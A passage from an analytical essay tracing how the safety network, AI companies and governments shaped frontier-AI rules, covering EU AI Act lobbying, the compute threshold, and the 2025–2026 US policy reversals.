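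The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment. It also dropped earlier wording that suggested treating all general-purpose systems as high risk, and instead gave makers of foundation models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group.

These records are better evidence than most of what survives from 2023 because they are dated, OpenAI wrote them for officials and not for the public, and its requests came nine months before the text that met them. As with a think tank's early advice, the match makes it more likely that the request had an effect. It does not show that OpenAI in particular was responsible, because Perrigo notes that Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to lighten the burden on large AI providers. Members of the Parliament might also have dropped a broad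 amendment for their own reasons. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments, which is common and does not make the comments any less effective.

The Brussels records also complicate the distraction argument. The requests dealt with products already on sale, and OpenAI supported them by describing its safeguards, such as telling users that they were talking to an AI. Nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that OpenAI used the threat of extinction. Officials thought after the first meeting that the company, like other large technology firms, feared overregulation. OpenAI used the ordinary arguments of a regulated business, several months before the public warnings of 2023. The Parliament's text of June 2023 gave it much of what it had asked for.

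OpenAI's behaviour is therefore less contradictory than it looks. In Brussels it wanted light duties on present products, and in Washington it proposed strict ones for future models. A single policy could include both, and it would appeal to a company with commercial motives as well as to many people in the safety network, who had always worried more about future models than about the faults of GPT-3.

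### Firms that wanted no frontier rules

Other companies opposed such rules openly. At the May hearing, IBM's Montgomery urged Congress to adopt "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so. IBM sold AI to other businesses and had no consumer chatbot, so it had little to gain from an agency for frontier models.

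*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of corporate influence on AI regulation, describes more of this opposition. Trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. In France, the former minister Cédric O, once known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company. In December 2023 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund politicians who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". The announcement came too late to affect the order or the summit, but the firm's founders had been arguing publicly against AI rules for months.

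Several of these opponents also accused their rivals of capturing regulators. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that make this charge when it serves their own interests, citing Andreessen Horowitz among others. If officials believed that licences were a plot by OpenAI, they would drop them, which would suit a firm that invests in smaller AI companies. The charge that frontier rules served big companies came from critics like Amba Kak as well as investors with large sums at stake.

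According to the study, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. These figures measure access, which companies used to ask for different things. The growth in lobbying could have strengthened or weakened the clauses on catastrophe, but much of it probably weakened them, since trade associations mostly opposed new rules.

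### What seventeen experts said

The study relies mainly on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. No interviewee worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry caused through an identifiable channel. They asked which channels mattered most in AI policy.

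Agenda-setting (steering which problems officials discuss and how they see them) came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, academic capture (influence through funding researchers) in 10, and control of information in 9.

Fifteen of the seventeen interviewees mentioned agenda-setting by industry, but mostly in a different sense from the company account. They described companies arguing that regulation would hand the AI race to China, that safety and innovation were opposed, or that their work was too important for governments to interfere with. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy.

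An AI ethics researcher came closest to making the distraction argument. This researcher thought the attention to text and images let police, military and surveillance uses escape notice, and that companies used talk of "dual-use" technology to direct regulators' attention elsewhere. This is the view of one interviewee out of seventeen, but the order does build its section on frontier models around the term "dual-use foundation model".

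A former congressional staffer gave the most useful explanation of why a company might want rules, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Other experts worried that the July commitments had "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation". Together, these remarks describe how industry could have influenced the order without raising fears of extinction. The step from promised tests to compulsory reports fits this explanation quite well.

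The interviews cannot show that industry access changed the policies. Experts can say which channels companies use, but hardly any would have seen contact such as a dinner lead to a change in a policy's text. They were asked about practices in early 2024, after the order and the summit. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels before asking which were important, and this probably raised the counts for the familiar ones. Wei and colleagues chose the interviewees from lists, searches and personal referrals, and warn that the sample was not random.

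Wei and colleagues did the study at RAND, with money from RAND's donors. They do not name the donors, but Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, the year RAND's researchers advised on the executive order. The finding that companies mostly want weaker rules is convenient for an institution that had helped with stronger ones, but it also matches what OpenAI did in Brussels, which is a reason to believe it. The larger limitation is that the study covered only companies' influence, so it cannot be used to compare their influence with the safety network's.

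### Sunak's job at Anthropic

Critics of the Bletchley summit can also point out that in 2025 Rishi Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, whose chief executive he had met at Downing Street in May 2023. In *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, called him the driving force behind the summit and said that his policies could be seen as beneficial to a company like Anthropic.

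ACOBA found none of the signs one might expect if Sunak had shaped policy in the hope of a reward from Anthropic. He had no one-to-one meetings with the company as prime minister, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to it. Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, and he said he would give the pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. However, it relied largely on what Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office told it, and an informal understanding would have left no record.

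The appointment is weak evidence even without these findings. Any AI company might want to hire a former prime minister who had hosted the first global AI summit, whatever his reasons for hosting it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The summit more plausibly led to the job than the other way round. Anyone making the case against Sunak also has to explain why his government asked the companies for their models' weights in 2023, a request that Anthropic and the others had strong commercial reasons to refuse.

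Ministers who expect to work in technology later may treat the industry more gently, even without any promise or plan. That could be true of Sunak, who studied at Stanford and invested in technology companies before he entered politics. It would help explain why he chose testing over legislation, but not why he focused on catastrophic risks.

### Shared people and shared money

In July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, 24 people from AI laboratories, think tanks and universities published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on managing the risks that the most capable models pose to public safety. They proposed safety standards for frontier models, ways to enforce those standards, and registration and reporting duties so that regulators could see what developers were doing. The 24 included Jess Whittlestone, whose 2021 proposal for monitoring AI had been cited in the British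 white paper.

Even if an official took the idea of a reporting duty from this paper, a historian would still not know whether to credit the companies or the safety network. The paper appeared nearly three months after Matheny had described such a duty to the Senate, so it was not the first source of the idea. It may have shown officials that some people inside the companies would accept a reporting duty.

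The two groups also have a financial link. Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic, so a rule that helped the company could also have helped him. The investment is unlikely to have been the motive behind the whole network, despite what some critics think, because Open Philanthropy began giving in this area in 2015 and launched CSET in 2019, while Anthropic was founded in 2021. It could still have affected which policies his grantees found natural to support in 2023, although nobody has produced a case of this.

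The clearest public evidence on that suspicion goes against it. Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board, wrote in April 2023 that the government should license frontier models. Two months later, Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing. The funder and the company would not have disagreed in public about the year's most important proposal if the stake and the board seat had given them one position.

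### Where the companies and the network wanted different things

Disagreements of this kind are the best evidence for distinguishing the two explanations. If officials adopted something the safety network wanted and the companies resisted, company influence could not explain it. If officials adopted only what the companies could accept, the companies would have set the limits, though the network might still have supplied the wording. The table compares some of the network's proposals with the companies' public statements and with the executive order.

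| Measure | Proposed in the safety network by | Companies' public positions | In the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | OpenAI for; Anthropic's Clark against; IBM against a new agency | No |
| Outside assessors who can hold a model back | Alstott, September 2023 | Altman for audits and a licence that an agency could withdraw | No |
| Clearer liability for developers | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Altman for "clear responsibility"; IBM for a standard of reasonable care | No |
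| Tests for self-replication | ARC Evals, by its own testing | Altman for | Yes, as reports |
| Compulsory reports on large training runs | Matheny, April 2023 | IBM for rules on uses only | Yes |

The pattern slightly favours the companies, because the measures that would have restricted them most are missing. But several of those measures needed an act of Congress, so they may be missing because of the limits of Biden's powers rather than lobbying. The self-replication tests don't help distinguish between the explanations, because both sides supported them.

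Compulsory reporting is the most promising case. The seven companies had offered to share information voluntarily, and the order turned part of that offer into a legal duty. The public record does not show whether any of them objected between July and October. If they did, and the White House imposed the duty after taking advice from RAND, that would be close to conclusive evidence for the preparation account. If one of the companies supplied the wording, the credit would go to industry instead. The list that Altman promised to send Kennedy would also help, since its date and contents would show how much of the order's testing section OpenAI had already proposed in May.

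The clearest conflict in the British record was over model weights. Hogarth's taskforce had staff from the safety network and the prime minister's support, but it could not get the weights, which the companies were very unwilling to hand over.

The order also supported AI research, which suited the companies but which Muehlhauser, who made the grants, had doubted. Governments have always liked to fund research, so they needed no lobbyist to persuade them. Still, on this question the usual alliance of industry and government easily prevailed over his caution.

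## Other jurisdictions and the reversals of 2025 and 2026

In 2023, drafters in both Washington and London had prepared experts within reach, so neither case shows what a government would have written without them. Rosa Runhardt advised looking for similar cases that lacked the supposed cause. No government fits that description exactly, but some rough comparisons are possible. The safety network seems to have had less access in some capitals than in others, and it kept growing after 2023 while American policy turned against its ideas and then partly back.

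### General-purpose AI in the European drafts

The European Union is the most useful comparison because it passed binding rules for the largest models, and there is less sign there than in Washington that people from the network helped write the policy. The rules changed a good deal before they passed.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None |
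| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Outside the law unless part of a high-risk application |
| Late 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk duties, with the details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for makers of foundation models |
| November 2023 | Spanish plan in the Council | Extra duties for "high-impact" models |
| December 2023 | Political deal | Strict duties for models with "systemic risk", lighter treatment for the rest |

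The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software that assessed students, for example, was high-risk and had to meet strict requirements. General-purpose models have no single use, so they did not fit the scheme, and the proposal did not mention them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, people were already calling for rules on these models in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. The Commission took public comments on its proposal that summer, and those submissions would help to show how many of the people making these early calls belonged to the safety network.

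Governments first proposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the EU's AI Act. Slovenia, which held the presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate EU laws, circulated a new Article 52a that would have let companies put general-purpose systems on the market without taking on any duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces part of the article. The drafters' examples were image recognition, translation and question answering, so they do not seem to have had catastrophic risks in mind.

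A year later the governments had changed their position. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, says that the Council proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems just after ChatGPT's launch. But ChatGPT is very unlikely to have been the reason. The Council was one week from finishing its draft when the chatbot appeared, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, and 27 governments could not have devised and agreed on a new set of duties in that time. OpenAI had also been lobbying Commission officials about the issue since June 2022, which it would have done only if such rules were already being considered.

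Officials in Brussels were paying attention to general-purpose models before the public had heard of them. The claim that ChatGPT prompted the Act's duties for these models therefore needs narrowing, though it had seemed able to pass a hoop test. ChatGPT can still explain why the rules became much stricter in 2023.

### Allies in Parliament

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. The leading members of the European Parliament working on the Act also responded to the pause letter with a statement calling for a global AI summit, according to *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, an event notice from the Berlin think tank SNV. SNV had invited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, to discuss the letter on 27 April, almost six weeks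 before the British government announced its own summit.

The members' response is direct evidence that a text from the safety network reached the people drafting Parliament's position. It is better evidence than von der Leyen's later use of the extinction statement, because these members were writing the law when they responded. But it does not link the letter to any clause. The members called for a summit, and the duties Parliament adopted on 14 June did not include a pause.

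Kai Zenner, an adviser to the Christian Democrat member Axel Voss, gave an explanation of Parliament's aims that had little to do with worries about extinction. Gstrein and colleagues report that the negotiators wanted developers to check early for problems such as language bias, to test performance, safety and cybersecurity, and to document their models well enough for others to understand them. Much of this could have come from the AI ethics field or from ordinary product regulation.

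The AI ethics field asked for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose AI (GPAI). In 2023 Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute published a policy brief with researchers from Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* says that more than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. In Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said that legislators should regulate chatbots because hospitals and banks would use them, and should not be distracted by "hype".

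The Future of Life Institute wanted the same models covered. Its *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) cited the warnings of AI pioneers as a reason for a strong Act, but it also referred to "ongoing and growing harms", a phrase that would fit Kak's argument too. The two camps competed for attention in Washington but lobbied for roughly the same thing in Brussels. If the safety network had stayed away, there would still have been an organised campaign to cover general-purpose models. This is the best evidence so far that the network made little difference to a major decision, but it applies only to the decision to regulate the models at all.

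The institute's paper does match the final text on one point. It recommended that the law treat foundation models and generative systems as forms of general-purpose AI. Parliament had also defined foundation models separately, but the final Act uses only the broader category. The advice came five months before the deal, which counts in favour of influence. But negotiators rushing to finish a long bill had their own reasons to prefer one definition to two, so the match makes influence only slightly more likely.

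### Paris, Berlin and Rome

The member states nearly removed the duties that autumn. Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed a stricter tier for "high-impact" foundation models. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a plan of 7 November under which the Commission alone would investigate breaches and could demand access to a model, and the strongest models would undergo red-team tests. The talks stalled on 10 November (Verfassungsblog, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, 2023) because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models and wanted codes of conduct instead. The three governments were still resisting at the end of November, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

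Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had repeated the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September, but her speech did not bind the three governments and had no visible effect on them.

The campaigners joined forces again. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Amnesty International's head, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments not to give in to the technology industry. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that voluntary codes were a weak substitute for law and that no other product "can autonomously deceive users". It also warned that Europe could fall behind the United States. Campaigners in Brussels could therefore point to the American policies as a standard, so the AI Act was not developing independently of them.

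Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, gives the most detailed explanation of why the three governments changed course. This is an undergraduate thesis at Peking University by Wang Zijian, who is not the Wang who wrote on process-tracing methods. Wang Zijian divides the negotiations into phases and compares the lobbying in each with the next draft. Google, Microsoft and other multinationals lobbied hard until June 2023 but, according to Wang, won nothing substantial. Then two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, began to lobby their own governments, and by December legislators had given up many of the strict duties. Wang attributes the small firms' success to better access, more credible information and a concern for technological independence that European officials shared.

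The thesis relies mainly on public documents and press reports, and it overstates the failure of the American firms, since Parliament's June text already gave OpenAI much of what it had requested the year before. Its main claim is plausible, though, and agrees with what is known about Cédric O, the former French minister who lobbied for Mistral. According to the thesis, the companies that got their way with governments were smaller firms that wanted fewer rules, whereas the usual account of company influence has large firms using fear of extinction to keep smaller rivals out.

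### The threshold of 10^25

The Act's negotiators settled the question in their last session, which lasted about 36 hours. A note by the Council of the EU (2023) had listed foundation models among twelve topics still open. The compromise kept two tiers. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a report that the law would automatically class a model as "systemic" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and that the EU's new AI Office could add others based on factors such as how many businesses used them. Most open-source models were exempt from the duties.

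The Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, test them against attack, report serious incidents and energy use, and protect them from intruders. According to Agence Europe, the codes of conduct remained only as a way to help companies comply with the law. The Act therefore went further than Biden's order, which required companies to report their testing and security measures but not to reduce any risk.

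The EU's computation threshold was also lower than the order's general threshold, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that, unlike the order's, it was relevant immediately. By July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed it, and by outside estimates a few more had, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The law only presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, approved of the duties the day after the deal but thought the threshold too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it.

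It is unclear who first proposed the figure. The method was familiar by December 2023. British ministers had floated it in March, two RAND witnesses had presented versions of it to the Senate, and Biden's order had used it 39 days before the European deal. The safety network had done a lot to circulate the idea, so it probably deserves some credit for the method. The choice of number may have had a different motive. A threshold that caught only GPT-4 and a handful of other models would have spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha, as Paris and Berlin wanted. If negotiators accepted it for that reason, a tool the network had promoted for safety also served European industrial policy.

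The term "systemic risk" also has a mixed history. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the December deal as a move from the original idea of "high" risk to "systemic" risk, and discusses the term's relation to the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. In a report on general-purpose AI that Gstrein and colleagues summarise, two researchers had used the term for the concentration of power in a few firms and the disruption of society. Its use in the AI Act therefore does not by itself show a concern with extinction.

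Kak's group wanted duties across the whole range of general-purpose systems, but the law concentrated them on the few largest models, which had always worried the safety network most. Critics could still see some crowding out in this, but France, Germany and Italy were responsible for the narrowing, and the Future of Life Institute had campaigned against them.

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's principal drafter of the original proposal, is the best witness to why the EU moved so fast in 2023. He told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025 that ChatGPT had caused "enormous time pressure" and that the pause letter had fed "apocalyptic scenarios". He said legislators added a section to an almost finished law instead of starting a separate one because their terms were about to end in spring 2024 and "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". Silicon Continent, a blog that wants the Act changed,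 reports the interview with approval. Mazzini now doubts that Europe should have regulated AI technology at all, so he has a motive to blame the additions, but his chronology holds up. The bill had been in negotiation since 2021 and an election was approaching, which is enough to explain the pace without any influence from funded experts.

Belfield's conditions in *Activism by the AI Community* implied that the network should have had more influence over the American order than over the Act, because experts have the most influence early in the process. The known facts fit this, since RAND's researchers worked with the White House on the order, while the Future of Life Institute was one campaigner among many in Brussels. But the EU, where the network had less access, ended up with the stricter law. Access to drafters may change what a text says without being the main reason a government can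 pass a strict one. The EU had a bill under way, a parliament willing to vote for it and a long history of regulating products, while Biden had no majority for a law and had to rely on a Korean War statute.

After the deal, people sympathetic to the network's concerns gained a more formal role. Bareis and colleagues note that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the code of practice that accompanies the rules. The threshold itself became outdated. In April 2026, four months before the rules were due to become enforceable, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon cross it and that the Commission had not promised an update, although experts and member states had asked for one.

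### The G7, the OECD and China

Governments also wrote joint texts on generative AI in 2023. The G7, a group of rich democracies, started the Hiroshima process, which led to a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published reports and later began collecting companies' accounts of how they follow the code.

Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, compared these initiatives with the Bletchley summit. She found that several overlapping centres of decision-making cooperated, but that a few developed countries dominated them. All three mostly focused on managing the risks of generative AI, gave the public a small role, and neglected what the technology should be for. She calls this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix" and thinks governments should instead use wide public participation to counter the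 power of the largest companies.

Her finding counts against the view that the safety network taught governments to see AI as a risk. The G7 and the OECD also treated it as one, and neither is known to have had the network's fellows on its staff. International officials tend to write about risks and codes of practice whatever the subject. But Britain and the United States, where the network was strongest, belong to both bodies and brought their own views to them. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, describes the Hiroshima process as aligned with the summits that Britain began. The comparison can therefore show that risk management was a common framing, but not that the G7 would have chosen it without those two governments.

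China would be a better test, since the advisers and fellowships that critics complained about were in Washington and London. Gstrein and colleagues list China and Brazil among the countries working on their own AI rules. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the passage on "catastrophic" harm, so a government that Horizon and RAND had not influenced could accept the idea. But signing text that others had negotiated required very little of Beijing. A domestic Chinese rule triggered by training computation would be far stronger evidence that governments arrive at such measures by themselves. The documented proposals of 2023 were American, British and European, as the preparation account would predict. However, a one-party state that already controls its technology companies may not need a reporting threshold.

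### The reversal of 2025

Comparing one country at two dates removes some of these difficulties. By 2025 the safety network had more people and more experience of government than in 2023, yet much of what it had helped to achieve was gone. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report large training runs.

Before these reversals, the network had a setback in California, where the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill known as SB 1047. According to Bareis and colleagues, it would have required safety tests, created an oversight board and made large companies liable for harm. The network had a more direct role in this bill than in any part of Biden's order that outsiders can trace, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in 2024.

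Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, argues that the British and American AI safety institutes now deal only with security and leave many harms to society unstudied. She reports that both countries refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in 2025. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American standards agency told scientists who worked with CAISI to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their lists of expected skills. The British institute removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public material.

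Rachovitsa regrets the loss of safety expertise, but most of the words she lists belong to the AI ethics field. Testing models for dangerous capabilities continued after both renamings, under officials who disliked the word "safety". The institutes remained after the politicians who founded them left office because they had become useful to governments concerned about hackers and weapons, while the reporting duty depended on one president's order.

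This comparison shows that a large network is not enough to keep a policy in place. It is weaker evidence on whether the network was necessary in 2023, because much else had changed, including the president and the importance that Washington attached to its race with China. The failure counts against the more dramatic versions of the manufactured-agenda account, because donors who could direct Washington's AI policy would not have lost it in a day.

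### Mythos and the order Trump did not sign

In spring 2026 the Trump administration began to reconsider. Anthropic had developed a model called Claude Mythos Preview that was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune on 6 May, reported that the White House was considering an executive order on how to evaluate frontier models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said models should be "proven safe" first, "just like an FDA drug". CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

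This episode is as close as the record comes to a repeat of 2023 with the network out of favour. SpaceWar, a news site, reports that the Future of Life Institute was spending $8 million on advertising to voters in five states in 2026, and that major White House figures were among the institute's fierce critics. Officials dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after he had spent only days at CAISI, saying that nobody had told them of his appointment. So it is unlikely that anyone in the network persuaded this White House to worry about AI. A product alarmed it, as ChatGPT had alarmed Biden's, and in both cases the president's officials turned to AI oversight soon afterwards. Together, the two episodes support the chatbot explanation of why officials paid attention to AI, provided that it covers other products too.

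The content of the policy is harder to interpret. A hostile administration considered much the same measure that Biden's officials had pursued, government testing before release. The idea may be an obvious one, since Hassett compared it to drug approval and Alstott had compared it to rocket launches, and someone could make either comparison without a donor's support. Or officials may have turned to testing because the work of 2023 had left a body in place to do it. Both explanations are probably true, and the second is some evidence that preparation mattered, though by then the government was paying for the testing body. The two administrations gave different reasons for testing. Goldman describes the new concern as one of immediate national security, with little of the Biden administration's interest in existential danger.

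The draft order was milder than its predecessor. It would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials negotiated the wording for weeks, and executives were on their way to the signing ceremony on 21 May when Trump postponed it indefinitely. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, called Trump that day to object, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Trump said he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

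Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most to gain from testing rules, had both indicated that they supported the order. They did not get their way, which suggests that AI companies as a group did not steer policy. The president listened instead to businessmen who wanted no rules. One of them, Musk, had signed the pause letter in 2023, and his company had just agreed to let CAISI test its models. Sacks reportedly feared that the scheme would work as a licence and that a later administration might make it compulsory. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 had set a precedent when they became partly compulsory that October.

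Biden's officials took about seven months to go from the Oval Office demonstration to a signed order, and they had to devise a testing institute along the way. Trump's officials could consult an existing institute and an earlier order, and they finished a draft much faster. The earlier preparation seems to have saved time, but it made no difference once Trump changed his mind.

By then the worry had supporters with no obvious connection to the donors of the 2010s. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter that week asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing. The poll should be discounted somewhat because it came from an advocacy group, but Bannon's signature can be taken at face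 value because he had little to gain from agreeing with effective altruists.

Even without the postponed order, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos on national security grounds, according to press reports that Kahn cites. It looked less closely at OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the British institute had found that model almost as capable. The officials were alarmed enough to act, but without an agreed rule they were in effect licensing one model from one company.
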